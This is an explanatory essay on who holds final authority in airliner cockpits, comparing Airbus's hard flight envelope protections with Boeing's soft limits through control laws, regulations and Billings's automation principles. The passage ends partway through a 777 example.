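# Who has the final say in the cockpit: Airbus flight envelope protection and Boeing pilot authority

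## What "final authority" means in an airliner cockpit

Flight envelope protection is a function of the computers that move the control surfaces of modern airliners. It prevents or discourages the pilot from leaving the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads for which engineers designed the aircraft. The Airbus A320 brought the function to mass-produced airliners in 1988, and Boeing followed with the 777 in the mid-1990s. When an Airbus's systems are working normally, the pilot cannot use the stick to take the aircraft past certain limits. A Boeing pilot gets warnings and feels the controls grow heavier, but can exceed the limits by pushing or pulling harder. The difference matters on very few flights, usually for a few seconds, but it can determine whether the aircraft stalls, breaks up or hits the ground.

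### Angle of attack, stall and load

Pitch is the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. Roll is rotation about the line from nose to tail, which banks the wings. How close the wing is to stalling depends on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which pitch and roll alone don't show. The angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the angle of the flight path. An aircraft flying level with its nose 5 degrees up has an angle of attack of about 5 degrees. If the nose stays 5 degrees up while the aircraft sinks along a path 10 degrees below the horizon, the angle of attack is about 15 degrees.

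Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a critical value. Beyond it, the air separates from the wing's upper surface and lift falls, which is a stall. *Angle of Attack Awareness*, a US Federal Aviation Administration fact sheet for pilots, stresses that a stall comes from exceeding the critical angle, not from flying too slowly. A wing can stall at any speed. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which is hard to do when they see the ground approaching and want to pull up.

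Load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g. In steady level flight it is 1 g. In a turn at constant height with bank angle φ it is 1/cos φ, so a 60-degree bank needs 2 g. Because lift rises with the square of speed, the stalling speed rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots at 1 g therefore stalls at about 170 knots at 2 g.

Engineers often draw the flight envelope as a chart of load factor against speed, bounded by the stall on the left, structural strength at the top, and maximum speed on the right. Past the stall, pulling harder yields less lift, so a limit just short of the critical angle of attack takes little away from the pilot, provided the sensors are right. Past the structural edge, the wing may still be able to produce more lift, at the risk of bending or breaking the airframe, so a limit there prevents the pilot from using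 lift they might want.

### From the pilot's hand to the control surface

Elevators on the tail control pitch, ailerons on the wings control roll, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. In a conventional jet, cables connect the pilot's control column to hydraulic valves, and hydraulic pressure moves the surfaces. If the pilot pulls the column back further, the elevators deflect further, even if the wing is about to stall.

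In a fly-by-wire aircraft, sensors turn the movement of the stick or column into an electrical signal. Computers combine that signal with measurements of speed, angle of attack and load factor, calculate the control surface positions, and send commands to the hydraulic actuators. The pilot's input may therefore specify a result, such as a certain load factor, while the computers set the surface angles. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a report for NASA, Billings (1991) pointed out that even in "manual" flight, the pilot's commands to such an aircraft pass through computers.

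Flight-control computers let designers choose what happens near the edge of the envelope. They can set a soft limit, where the handling gets steadily worse or the controls get heavier, or a hard limit, which the pilot cannot exceed. The industry calls both "envelope protection", though Billings thought "envelope limitation" was a better name for hard limits.

The choice between hard and soft limits arose first in fighters. Billings cites a *Flight International* editorial that contrasted the American F-16, which had hard limits, with the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27, whose pilots could go past the limits, although handling got worse as they did. The chief test pilot of Mikoyan, the MiG's maker, admitted that soft limits took more work and that an air force might not prefer them, but argued that they made fuller use of the pilot's intellect.

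Automation had overridden pilots before fly-by-wire. After the Second World War, some propeller aircraft carried a device that sensed a loss of thrust and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce the drag of a failed engine. Once armed, it did this without the pilot's approval. Billings notes that the device helped greatly when it worked, but that several accidents followed when it shut down healthy engines.

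### Authority over the aircraft and authority in law

Final authority is the power to determine what the aircraft does when the pilot's inputs conflict with the automation. If a pilot holds the stick fully back and the computers will not raise the nose any further, the computers have final authority over pitch at that moment, even though the pilot is flying by hand.

Aviation law uses "final authority" in a different sense. Under the US rule, the eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the captain is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the captain may depart from any rule in that part of the regulations as far as necessary, but must explain the departure in writing if the regulator asks. The international standard, *Rules of the Air* from ICAO, the UN civil aviation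 agency, similarly makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not" and gives that pilot final authority over the disposition of the aircraft.

These provisions rank the captain above other people. The US airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the captain authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers and their duties". The UK CAA's *CAT.GEN.MPA.105 Responsibilities of the commander* gives the commander authority to issue all commands. *Who's the boss*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, compares the position to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail. The comparison is apt because that captain outranked everyone aboard but was still bound by the ship's physical limits, such as its inability to sail straight into the wind.

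None of these rules specifies what the elevators must do when the pilot pulls back on the controls. The emergency clause lets a captain break an operating rule, but it does not override a limit in the flight-control software. So an Airbus captain has final authority in law but not over the aircraft at the edge of its flight envelope. The captain is still answerable for the outcome, even though a limit set by someone else may have helped determine it.

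### Delegating control, and being able to take it back

An autopilot also moves the controls without the pilot's hand. Switching it on costs the pilot no final authority as long as the pilot can switch it off and fly. Billings described a range of such arrangements:

- Under *management by delegation*, the pilot sets a heading, height or speed and the autopilot holds it.
- Under *management by consent*, the automation waits for the pilot's approval before it starts a new phase of flight.
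- Under *management by exception*, it carries on unless the pilot objects.
- In *autonomous operation*, it follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the pilots.

The A320 has features at both ends of this range. It will not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enables it, which Billings believed to be the first use of management by consent in an aircraft. But he classed its envelope limits as autonomous. They operate all the time, and pilots can exceed them only by turning off parts of the flight-control computers or by flying below the values at which the protections cut out.

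Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued at an aviation conference that a human can delegate authority to a machine and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome (Aerospace America, 2026). By that standard, a hard limit is not delegation, because the pilot never handed the authority over and can recover it only by disabling part of the control system, if there is time.

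A pilot with final authority may not have time to use it. Practical authority is what the pilot can make the aircraft do in the seconds available, whatever the rules or manuals say. To use an override, a pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the automation is doing, remember which action defeats it, and have enough strength and height left to carry it out. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a research review, cites a 2013 working group's finding that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* lists over-reliance on these systems and incomplete knowledge of them among the factors that can lead to a loss of normal flight.

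Pritchett's explanation is that people are bad at watching for rare failures, a point she traced to a 1951 report. She also noted that equipment malfunctions on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights, and that pilots typically handle this as routine work. A crew can be bad at monitoring but good at fixing problems, so its practical authority may depend on which of these an emergency requires.

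### Billings's argument for keeping the human in command

The best-known case for pilot authority is the set of principles in Billings's report. They follow step by step from a premise he called axiomatic in civil aviation, that the human operator bears the ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight.

1. *The human must be in command.* A person who answers for the outcome needs the power to affect it. Billings added an engineering reason: digital systems fail in unpredictable ways, and someone has to continue the flight when they do.
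2. *To command, the human must be involved.* The pilot needs an active role, either flying the aircraft or directing the people and machines that fly it.
3. *To be involved, the human must be informed.* Without information about the flight, Billings wrote, decisions "approach randomness".
4. *The human must be able to monitor the automation, so the automation must be predictable.* A pilot can spot a fault only by comparing what the system does with what it ought to do.
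5. *The automation must also monitor the human, and each must know the other's intent.* People fail as well, and no monitor can catch an error without knowing what the other party is trying to do.

Billings argued that the commander should be a person because aircraft fail in ways nobody foresaw. He cited the engine failure that crippled a United Airlines DC-10 at Sioux City in 1989 and the fuselage failure of an Aloha Airlines 737 over Hawaii. People can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and draw analogies between problems, and in 1991 he saw no computer that could do so outside narrow, well-understood domains.

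A hard limit can satisfy nearly all of these principles. It can be entirely predictable, the pilot can know exactly where it lies, and the pilot can be flying by hand when the aircraft reaches it. But it challenges the reasoning that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the flight. Command requires more than involvement and information, because a fully informed pilot may still be unable to get the manoeuvre he or she judges necessary. Billings preferred soft limits. He warned that limits on authority may leave pilots unable to fulfil their responsibility, and that designers should not rule out an override "without truly compelling reasons".

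A defender of hard limits can accept that the captain is responsible for the flight but deny that the captain must therefore have full control of the aircraft. People are often responsible for outcomes they only partly control. A captain is responsible for a flight through bad weather but can't control the weather, so perhaps that responsibility covers only what the controls allow. This is a reasonable view of blame, but it fits the law poorly, because neither the US rule nor ICAO's makes the captain less responsible in an aircraft with hard limits.

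Billings's own report contains a stronger reply. He wrote that human error contributes to about two-thirds of airline accidents, so aircraft should tolerate errors by trapping them or softening their effects. He cited the A320's envelope limits as one way to do that. The limits protect passengers when a pilot is wrong but also take authority away from a pilot who is right, so the case for them depends on how often each happens and how much harm follows.

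Billings had little evidence on this. He mentioned an abrupt 50-degree banked turn to avoid a collision, and several cases in which pilots exceeded the permitted load factor and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. The turn is weak evidence against hard limits in general, because at constant height it needs only about 1.6 g, and only a very low limit would have prevented it. The load factor cases are better evidence, but he gave no comparable count of pilots who exceeded a limit by mistake. He conceded that such emergencies are so rare that either philosophy is hard to support with data.

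### The limit as a decision made in advance

Engineers chose the limit's value and tested it, and a regulator approved the aircraft, years before the flight on which it mattered, so this is not simply a contest between a human and a machine. Billings told designers to recognise that hard limits place them, rather than the pilots, "in the position of ultimate command".

The designers had test data, records of earlier accidents, and months to think, but they could not know the circumstances of this flight. The pilots know some or all of those circumstances, but they may have only three seconds to act and may misunderstand what is happening.

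A rule built into an aircraft's automation can be wrong for the situation the pilot faces. Billings described electronic controllers that cut an engine to idle if it began to overspeed, whether or not the other engines were running. This is a sensible way to save an engine, but a pilot whose other engine has already failed might willingly wreck the remaining one to reach a runway. Billings called the feature potentially insubordinate. The Charlotte accident of July 1994 involved a similar weakness in a warning system. According to Gawron, the designers of a DC-9's windshear alert had suppressed the warning while the flaps were moving, and the aircraft met severe windshear at 275 feet while its flaps were in motion.

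Soft limits are also decided in advance, since designers choose when the controls become heavier and by how much, but the pilot can override them in flight. A manufacturer can also combine approaches in one aircraft. Douglas automated most of the management of the MD-11's onboard systems, on the principle that if designers know what they want the pilot to do, the aircraft should do it. But Douglas did not fully automate actions that would irreversibly affect the aircraft's ability to complete its flight, and it let pilots override the angle-of-attack protection with extra force.

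Billings's last principle, that each party should know the other's intent, is hard to satisfy when the designers are not in the cockpit. Pilots can learn what the designers intended from manuals and training, but the designers' software can infer the pilot's intent only from sensor readings and the position of the controls. A stick held fully back sends the same signal whether the pilot is clearing a ridge or has misread the instruments.

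## Hard limits: how Airbus flight computers refuse a pilot's command

Airbus designed the A320 so that a pilot could hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. Bernard Ziegler, a French fighter and test pilot who became Airbus's head of engineering, is the person most closely associated with this choice. In its announcement of his death, Airbus (2021) credited him with a leading part in bringing digital fly-by-wire and sidesticks to airliners, and with recognizing that the control software could include envelope protection. In *A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler*, Malinge (2021), who had worked for him, wrote that Ziegler expected the change to reduce the risk of loss of control in flight.

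A crew can lose control of an aircraft by stalling it, overspeeding it, rolling it too far or overstressing it. Airbus describes loss of control as a leading cause of accidents since the beginning of aviation, and gives each of these errors its own protection. Ziegler's design was also meant for emergencies in which the pilot has control but needs all the lift the wing can produce, such as a warning of high ground ahead, a sudden loss of headwind near the runway, or another aircraft on a collision course.

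In those emergencies, the pilot of a conventional jet has to pull until the stall warning starts and then hold the aircraft just short of the stall, because pulling too gently wastes height and pulling too hard stalls the wing. In an A320, the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and keep it there. In *Tuning Low Speed Protections* (2023), Airbus tells crews who suddenly need the best manoeuvrability to apply full back stick "as necessary, without any limitation". When the Flight Safety Foundation honoured Ziegler, it singled out this ability to use maximum control inputs while the aircraft stays within safe limits (*President's Citation*, 1999).

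"Maximum performance" is a slight overstatement, because the computers stop a little short of the angle of attack that gives the most lift. A test pilot with time to prepare might get slightly more from the wing, but the relevant comparison is with an airline pilot who has had a few seconds' warning and may never have flown close to a stall outside a simulator.

### What the stick commands in ordinary flight

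Once an A320 is established in flight, moving the stick forward or back commands a load factor, not an elevator position. With the stick at neutral, the computers hold about 1 g and the aircraft keeps to its present path. Pulling back commands more than 1 g, so the path curves upward, and when the pilot lets go, the aircraft roughly holds the new path. The computers also adjust the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface that carries the elevators, so the pilot doesn't have to trim the aircraft by hand. Moving the stick sideways commands a roll rate, and when the pilot releases it, the computers hold the bank angle.

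Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, engineers at the German Aerospace Center and the FAA, trace the pitch law to a quantity that researchers defined in the 1960s and called C* ("C-star"):

C* = Δn + (V₀/g) × q

Here Δn is the change in load factor at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. In a steady pull-up at speed V, the change in load factor equals Vq/g, so the two terms are equal at 240 knots and the pitch-rate term is larger at lower speeds. The computers compare the value the stick commands with the measured value and adjust the elevators until they match. Airbus uses a variant in which the weight on pitch rate changes with airspeed.

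This law makes it easier to fly a chosen path, but it removes a natural safeguard. If a conventional aircraft slows below the speed the pilot trimmed it for, its nose tends to drop and it regains speed. A pilot who wants to fly slower has to keep pulling, and can feel it. Under C*, an aircraft with too little thrust holds its path and loses speed while the stick stays at neutral and feels the same.

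US certification rules require the natural behaviour, known as speed stability, so Airbus had to show regulators that its design was equally safe without it. Niedermeier and Lambregts explain that envelope protection met this need by restoring speed stability at the fast and slow edges of the envelope. The low-speed and high-speed protections therefore compensate for the A320 control law's lack of speed stability as well as catching pilot errors, and Airbus could not have removed them and kept the rest.

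### Load factor, pitch, bank and speed

The full set of protections belongs to *normal law*, the control law in use when the flight-control system is healthy.

The A320's flight computers limit load factor to between +2.5 g and −1 g with the flaps and slats retracted, and between +2 g and 0 g with them extended. The stick commands load factor up to and at the limit, but no stick position commands more. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the A350 gives the same four figures as the least manoeuvring capability the limiter must leave the pilot. Special conditions are rules the agency writes for one aircraft model when its general rules don't cover a new feature. On the A380, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006), the limiter works in both normal and alternate modes and the pilot cannot override it.

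The computers limit pitch to 30 degrees above the horizon, or 25 degrees at low speed, and to 15 degrees below it. As the nose nears a limit, the stick gradually stops moving it further, and the attitude holds steady even if the pilot keeps pulling.

Up to 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft holds whatever angle the pilot leaves it in. Beyond that, the pilot has to keep the stick deflected or the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. Full deflection holds 67 degrees, the maximum. A level turn at that bank needs 1/cos 67°, or about 2.56 g, so the load factor limit would rule out a much steeper level turn anyway. The maximum bank falls to 45 degrees when high-speed protection is active. The same reduction applies during angle-of-attack protection, according to *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, FlyByWire Simulations' documentation for its flight simulator model of the aircraft.

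High-speed protection begins at or just above the maximum operating speed (VMO, or MMO when given as a Mach number). The computers add a nose-up command that gradually overrides the pilot's forward push on the stick. According to *A320 Flight Control Laws*, a set of training notes, the stick can no longer lower the nose at about 16 knots above VMO or Mach 0.04 above MMO. If the pilot lets go of the stick, the aircraft gradually returns towards its normal speed range and levels its wings.

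The high-speed limit also affects how much speed margin engineers must design into the airframe. US rules require a margin between an aircraft's cruising speed and its design dive speed, based on what would happen if it were upset into a dive. An Airbus with high-speed protection will not fly the dive that the rule describes, so the company asked to use a smaller margin on the A380. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on the A350's high-speed protection allow the dive speed to account for the protection, subject to several requirements. Detected loss of the protection must occur less than once in 1,000 flight hours, and when it does occur, the pilots must be warned and must observe a lower maximum speed. If a pilot could cancel the protection at will without slowing down, the aircraft would have less margin than the ordinary rule provides.

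### Angle of attack

The protection against stalling has three thresholds, which Airbus calls alpha prot, alpha floor and alpha max, in order of increasing angle of attack.

When the angle of attack exceeds *alpha prot*, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor. Neutral corresponds to alpha prot and fully back to alpha max, with intermediate positions in proportion. Automatic trim also stops, so the stabiliser no longer follows the pilot's nose-up commands. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft settles at alpha prot instead of continuing to slow down, and the pilot has to push the stick forward to leave the protected range.

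At *alpha floor*, the autothrust commands full thrust whatever the position of the thrust levers, even if the autothrust was off. On an approach, this function is available only down to 100 feet above the ground, but the limit on angle of attack still works below that height.

*Alpha max* is the hard limit. *High Angle-of-Attack Protection*, a text in the style of an Airbus manual, explains that if a crew holds full back stick, the aircraft will stabilise just short of the stall, where it can still make gentle turns. It tells crews to fly there deliberately only for short periods, when they need the most lift.

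Engineers can set the angle-of-attack protection only after test pilots have found the aircraft's limit. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) describes how they do this at high altitude with the flaps retracted. The aircraft shakes more as the angle of attack rises, and the limit is the point at which the shaking would deter a crew from going further. This limit falls as Mach number rises. The pilots measure it at a range of Mach numbers in direct law, which has no protections. They then return to normal law and tune the protection with steady and abrupt manoeuvres, up to full back stick, to allow as much manoeuvrability as possible without exceeding the measured limit.

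Alpha floor's extra thrust would disturb ordinary flying if it came in too early and would be of little use if it came in too late. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1988) for the A320 therefore required that a pilot be able to bank 40 degrees at landing approach speed, which is at least 1.23 times the stalling speed, without triggering it. A 40-degree level turn needs 1.31 g, which raises the stalling speed by a factor of √1.31, or 1.14, so the aircraft is then flying at 1.23/1.14, or about 1.08 times the stalling speed in the turn. Alpha floor must not trigger until the aircraft is at least that close to a stall. If the stalling speed in straight flight is 120 knots, the extra thrust can come in at about 129 knots but not much earlier.

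### A full pull, step by step

Suppose an A320 is descending at 150 knots with its flaps partly extended, its speed brakes out and its engines idling. Speed brakes are panels on top of the wing that add drag and reduce lift. At its current weight, the aircraft stalls at 120 knots in level flight. A ground-proximity warning sounds, and the pilot pulls the stick fully back and holds it there.

1. The stick initially commands 2 g, the load limit with flaps extended. But lift rises with the square of speed, so at 150 knots the wing can produce at most (150/120)², or about 1.56 g. The aircraft will reach its angle-of-attack limit before its load limit.
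2. The elevators raise the nose and the angle of attack passes alpha prot. Full back stick now commands alpha max. The automatic trim stops, and the speed brakes retract even though their lever is still in the extended position.
3. At alpha floor the autothrust commands full power. Engines take several seconds to accelerate from idle, so most of the initial climb comes from the aircraft's existing speed.
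4. The aircraft settles at alpha max. At first lift exceeds weight and the flight path bends upward. As speed falls, the extra lift disappears, and any further climb depends on thrust.
5. When the danger has passed, the pilot eases the stick forward. Full thrust stays on until the pilot disconnects the autothrust and sets the power by hand.

The pilot decided to climb, and the computers set the angle of attack, speed brakes and thrust, so the pilot did not have to remember the speed brakes or judge how close the wing was to stalling. But none of these functions can create energy, so if the engines have failed or respond too late, the aircraft can sink into the ground at alpha max without stalling.

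### Alternate, direct and abnormal-attitude laws

The protections depend on measurements and on working computers. When enough of these fail, the system reverts to a simpler law. Airbus states that the normal-law protections survive any single system failure but that some or all may be lost after certain combinations. On the A320, the main laws work as follows:

| Law | What the stick commands in pitch | Protections | How the aircraft enters it |
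|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor, or angle of attack near the stall | All | In use when the system is healthy |
| Alternate | Load factor | Load factor limit; pitch and bank limits lost; speed protections weakened or lost | Several failures, such as the loss of two of the three air data units |
| Direct | Elevator position | None | Further failures, or lowering the landing gear in alternate law |
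| Abnormal-attitude | Load factor, without automatic trim | Load factor limit | The aircraft is far outside its normal envelope |

In alternate law, the low-speed limit is soft. An A320 that still has good speed data tends to lower its nose when it gets too slow, but the pilot can override this by pulling back on the stick and stall the aircraft. In direct law, the elevators move in proportion to the stick, as in an older jet, and the pilot must trim by hand. If all the electronic flight controls fail temporarily, the crew can still use mechanical connections to the rudder and the stabiliser trim.

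Abnormal-attitude law applies when a violent upset has put the aircraft outside the protected range, for instance banked well past 90 degrees. The ordinary protections might then hinder the pilot's recovery, so the computers drop most of them and connect sideways stick movement directly to the roll controls.

In normal law, a pilot who urgently needs lift should pull the stick fully back and hold it, but after reversion to alternate or direct law, doing the same thing can stall the aircraft, and crews have done this with fatal results. The A320 doesn't need a stall warning in normal law, so a warning may mean that the protection has gone. Airbus therefore tells crews to start the stall recovery at once if the warning sounds.

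Crews have to adjust to a backup control law when something has already gone wrong, often with several other alarms sounding. Niedermeier and Lambregts point out that each backup law has its own characteristics and so demands more of the crew. They also describe simulator trials by Gautrey in which pilots expected those used to a C*-type law to have a harder time after reversion, mainly because they would have to relearn how to trim. More reliable protections make reversion rarer, but they also give crews less practice flying without them. Airbus has reduced the problem somewhat by keeping more functions available after reversion, and says that since 2020 it has been adding alerts and protections in alternate law across its whole fly-by-wire family.

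### What regulators required of a hard limit

In 1988 the FAA's general rules did not anticipate an airliner that would decline to follow the pilot. The agency neither prohibited hard limits nor required them. Its special conditions for the A320 instead specified how much freedom a limit had to leave the pilot:

- The load limit could be no lower than 2.5 g, or 2 g with flaps and slats extended.
- The roll limit could not prevent a bank of up to 65 degrees, and the pitch limit could not prevent the attitudes needed for emergency manoeuvres.
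- Each protection had to take effect smoothly and without interfering with the pilot's ability to change the flight path satisfactorily.
- A failure, including a sensor failure, must not tighten a limit so far that the pilot could no longer manoeuvre safely.
- If the aircraft ended up outside the protected range anyway, the protections must not hinder its recovery.

Besides protecting the pilot from an overly strict limit, the conditions require the limit to work. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2024) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range relative of the A320, state that the pilot must not be able to stall the aircraft by manoeuvring it. Test crews must hold the stick against its rear stop, in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, until the aircraft stabilises. In ice-free air, they must repeat the test while slowing as quickly as the aircraft can. The aircraft must reach its limit about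 as quickly as a conventional airliner would, so the protection cannot prevent stalls by making the controls sluggish. If the aircraft meets these conditions, the manufacturer can leave out the stall warning in normal operation, but must provide one for when the protection fails.

The FAA has since replaced many of its numerical requirements with general ones. *Special Conditions* (2023), for the same aircraft, requires that protections not "unduly limit" manoeuvring or interfere with manoeuvres required in normal and emergency operations. The Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union, supported these conditions. The general wording can cover emergencies that a list of numbers would miss, but someone still has to decide in advance which manoeuvres an emergency might require.

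### Why there is no override switch

During the 1988 rulemaking, one commenter asked the FAA to require a way to override the limits, citing studies in which pilots wanted one. The FAA declined, replying that the limits were broad enough for safe manoeuvring, that the A320 would drop protections after certain failures, and that its rules already required the aircraft to be able to recover from abnormal attitudes.

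This reply addresses a limit set in the wrong place, but it works less well for a correct limit applied to a false measurement. If a faulty sensor reports a high angle of attack, the computers may lower the nose of an aircraft that is nowhere near a stall. The FAA responded with the rule on sensor failures, which makes designers responsible for foreseeing them.

The A320's design suggests two arguments against a simple switch for turning off the protections, whatever weight Airbus gave them. First, the protections are most valuable when a pilot is startled or mistaken, which is also when a pilot might reach for an override. Second, some of them, such as speed stability and the dive-speed margin, help the aircraft meet certification standards, so switching them off would do more than let the pilot pull harder. Neither argument shows that an override would do more harm than good, and that question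 is still disputed.

Crews can still remove most of the protections indirectly. The A320 has three air data units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack. If the crew switches off two of them, the computers no longer have enough independent data to compare, and the system reverts to alternate law, without angle-of-attack protection. Crews have done this in flight when false readings were causing the computers to push the nose down.

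This gives the crew a form of final authority, but perhaps little in practice, because they have to diagnose the problem and find the right switches while one of them holds the stick back. They may have several minutes to do this at cruising altitude but only seconds near the ground. They also lose the pitch and bank limits, which may have been working properly.

### Final authority in Airbus's own philosophy

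Airbus's stated cockpit philosophy also puts the pilot in charge. *Main differences between Airbus and Boeing* (alf5071h, 2004), a post on a pilots' forum, reproduces its ten principles. Under the first, the pilot is ultimately responsible for safety and "has final authority with adequate information and means to exercise this authority". Under the second, the pilot gets full authority through simple, intuitive actions, while the design aims to eliminate the risk of overstressing or overcontrolling the aircraft.

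The hard limits do not conflict with the principle if "final authority" has its legal meaning. But the principle also includes the "means to exercise" that authority, which sounds like a claim about the aircraft. Read that way, it is false at the edge of the flight envelope, because the flight computers will not let a pilot pull 3 g in normal law.

The second principle can reconcile the two if "full authority" means access to everything the aircraft can safely do. On that reading, a hard limit may even add to a pilot's practical authority. In the ground-proximity example, the pilot got nearly all the available lift with one crude movement, while a pilot in an older jet might have held back for fear of stalling. The FAA has similarly suggested that A350 pilots may feel freer to use full stick when they know the system will protect the structure.

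How well a hard limit serves the pilot's aim depends on the limit. The angle of attack limit does this best. A pilot pulling back near the ground wants to climb, and the limit serves that aim while refusing the literal command. The load factor limit does it less well, because the wing may have more lift to give and a pilot might knowingly accept damage to avoid a collision. In that case, the computers block the result the pilot wants as well as the command. The pitch and bank limits could also, in principle, prevent an attitude that the pilot has good reason to want.

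The reconciliation fails when the computers receive false data. If they lower the nose while the pilot is trying to hold level flight, the pilot's command is within the envelope, yet no simple, intuitive movement of the stick will restore control. The crew then has to use two switches on the overhead panel to exercise final authority, and may not think of them in time.

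## Soft limits: how Boeing flight computers resist a pilot and then yield

At the Farnborough Air Show in July 2000, Boeing said it believed that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". Airbus also says that the pilot has final authority, but Boeing applies the principle to the controls themselves. The 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, therefore has soft limits. The Boeing engineer Bartley explained in *Boeing B-777* (2001) that these limits are meant to tell pilots when a command would take the aircraft outside its normal envelope, without preventing them from giving it.

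### Boeing's reasons

An earlier account of Boeing's philosophy was less absolute. Harty Stoll of Boeing presented slides on the company's cockpit design at a NASA conference in October 1989, and Morello (1990) printed them in the proceedings, *Aviation Safety/Automation Program Conference*. *Boeing flight deck design philosophy* (Stoll, 1990) lists three principles: simple operation for the crew, redundant equipment and automated features. Stoll assigned guidance, control, navigation, separation from other aircraft and operating onboard systems to the crew, but the slides do not contain the phrase "final authority".

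Stoll did not oppose automation. Some crews had crashed after forgetting to switch on the heating for their airspeed probes, so Boeing made the heating come on automatically with the engines. But Stoll warned that automation could leave pilots understanding less of the aircraft, less able to fall back on their own skills, and unaware of what the designer had intended.

The 2000 statement offered little argument for the override itself. Boeing's main evidence was research showing that people do complicated tasks better, especially under stress, when they get cues through several senses. This is a good reason to build controls that move and push back, but it doesn't show that a pilot should be able to stall the aircraft. To justify the override, Boeing needs something like Billings's argument that someone must deal with emergencies designers did not foresee.

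Much of the statement was about money, and Boeing promised "superior value to airlines" in the headline. Boeing said that nine out of ten pilots had trained on a conventional wheel and column. It also said that training a pilot for the 777 cost 18 to 32 percent less than for a competing aircraft, a saving of $180,000 to $315,000 per aircraft, and took 22 days instead of 26 to 29. An airline could also use one pool of pilots to crew several Boeing models. FlightGlobal described the 777's cockpit as deliberately evolutionary, partly to keep conversion training short.

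These are a manufacturer's sales figures, and they would have been a reason to keep familiar controls even if hard limits were just as safe. But the commercial and safety arguments overlap, because a pilot who moves from an older Boeing brings habits that still work.

### A column that feels like an older jet's

The mechanical feel of the 777's control column is artificial. In *Boeing's Seventh Wonder*, Norris (1995) explains that the computers that position the control surfaces also calculate how heavy the column should feel. The column gets stiffer as airspeed rises, as in Boeing's older jets.

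In pitch, the 777 and 787 use the same C* quantity as Airbus, a blend of load factor and pitch rate, but Boeing added a term for airspeed. Niedermeier and Lambregts give the result, called C\*U, in a form equivalent to this:

C\*U = C\* − K × (V − V_ref)

Here V is the airspeed, V_ref is a reference speed and K is a constant. When the column is at neutral, the computers adjust the elevators to hold C\*U at zero, so C\* must equal K × (V − V_ref). If the aircraft is flying slower than V_ref, this value is negative, so the nose drops and the aircraft regains speed. Boeing had to keep K small because a strong correction would work against the pilot's changes of flight path.

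The pilot sets the reference speed with trim switches on the control wheel. To fly slower, the pilot must trim again or keep pulling, a cue that the A320's stick does not give in ordinary flight.

The speed term also gave Boeing more freedom in choosing its limits. Because the 777 has speed stability throughout, Boeing could certify its control law under the existing rules and, unlike Airbus, did not need protections to compensate for a lack of speed stability.

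### What happens near the limits

Suppose a 777 is in Normal mode, its equivalent of Airbus's normal law, and the pilot keeps pulling back to hold altitude while the speed falls.

1. Below the reference speed, the nose tends to drop, and the pilot has to pull or trim to keep it up.
2. At a minimum manoeuvring speed, the trim switches stop working in the slow direction. The pilot can fly slower only by holding the column back against a force that trimming can't remove.
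3. Close to the stalling speed, the force needed for each further bit of column movement rises more steeply. The automatic trim also stops, so the stabiliser no longer helps to raise the nose.
4. If the autothrottle is armed but not active, it can switch itself on just before the stick shaker starts. According to *777 THR mode logic*, a post on a pilots' forum, it then adds thrust to regain the minimum manoeuvring speed or the speed the pilot selected, whichever is higher.
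5. The stick shaker vibrates the column. If the pilot still keeps pulling, the aircraft stalls.

The fourth step depends on the autothrottle's mode. After Asiana flight 214 crashed at San Francisco in 2013, the NTSB, the US accident investigator, asked in its *Safety Recommendation* (2014) for training that shows 777 pilots when the autothrottle does not protect them at low speed.

Overspeed protection works similarly. The pilot cannot trim the aircraft to fly faster than its maximum operating speed, and has to keep pushing the column forward to stay above it. In roll, a motor turns the control wheel against the pilot once the bank passes a set angle. Bartley explains that the pilot can still bank further by applying more force than the motor.

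The 777 has no counterpart to Airbus's limits on pitch attitude and load factor. Rogers (1999), in a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, found that a heavier column is the pilot's only cue that the aircraft has reached 2.5 g. Aviation Today (1999) therefore overstated the warnings for load factor when it wrote that sounds, visual warnings and heavier controls alert the pilot as the 777 nears its limits.

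The 787 keeps the 777's pitch law but differs in roll. The 777's wheel works much like a conventional one, while the 787's computers hold the bank angle when the pilot stops turning the wheel, as Airbus computers do.

Soft limits also disappear after failures. If the 777 loses all its air data, for example, the system drops into Secondary mode, which has no envelope protection. In Direct mode, the control surfaces follow the pilot's controls without any input from the primary flight computers. The system enters this mode automatically after more serious failures, and the pilot can also select it with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. Rogers noted that Airbus offered no comparably quick way to get direct control. A 777 crew still has to realise that the computers are at fault before using the switch, but in the meantime they can often counter a mistaken protection with force on the controls.

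When the flight controls revert to a degraded mode, a Boeing crew probably has to adjust less in one respect. A 777 pilot should ease off the back pressure when the stick shaker starts, whatever the mode, while an Airbus pilot has to stop relying on full back stick after the reversion.

### The same full pull in a 777

In a 777 version of the earlier A320 example, the aircraft is descending at 150 knots with its speed brakes out and its engines idling. The ground-proximity warning sounds, and the pilot pulls the column fully back.

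1. The nose rises quickly. No software limit holds the aircraft to 2 g, but this makes no difference, because the wing can again produce only about 1.56 g.
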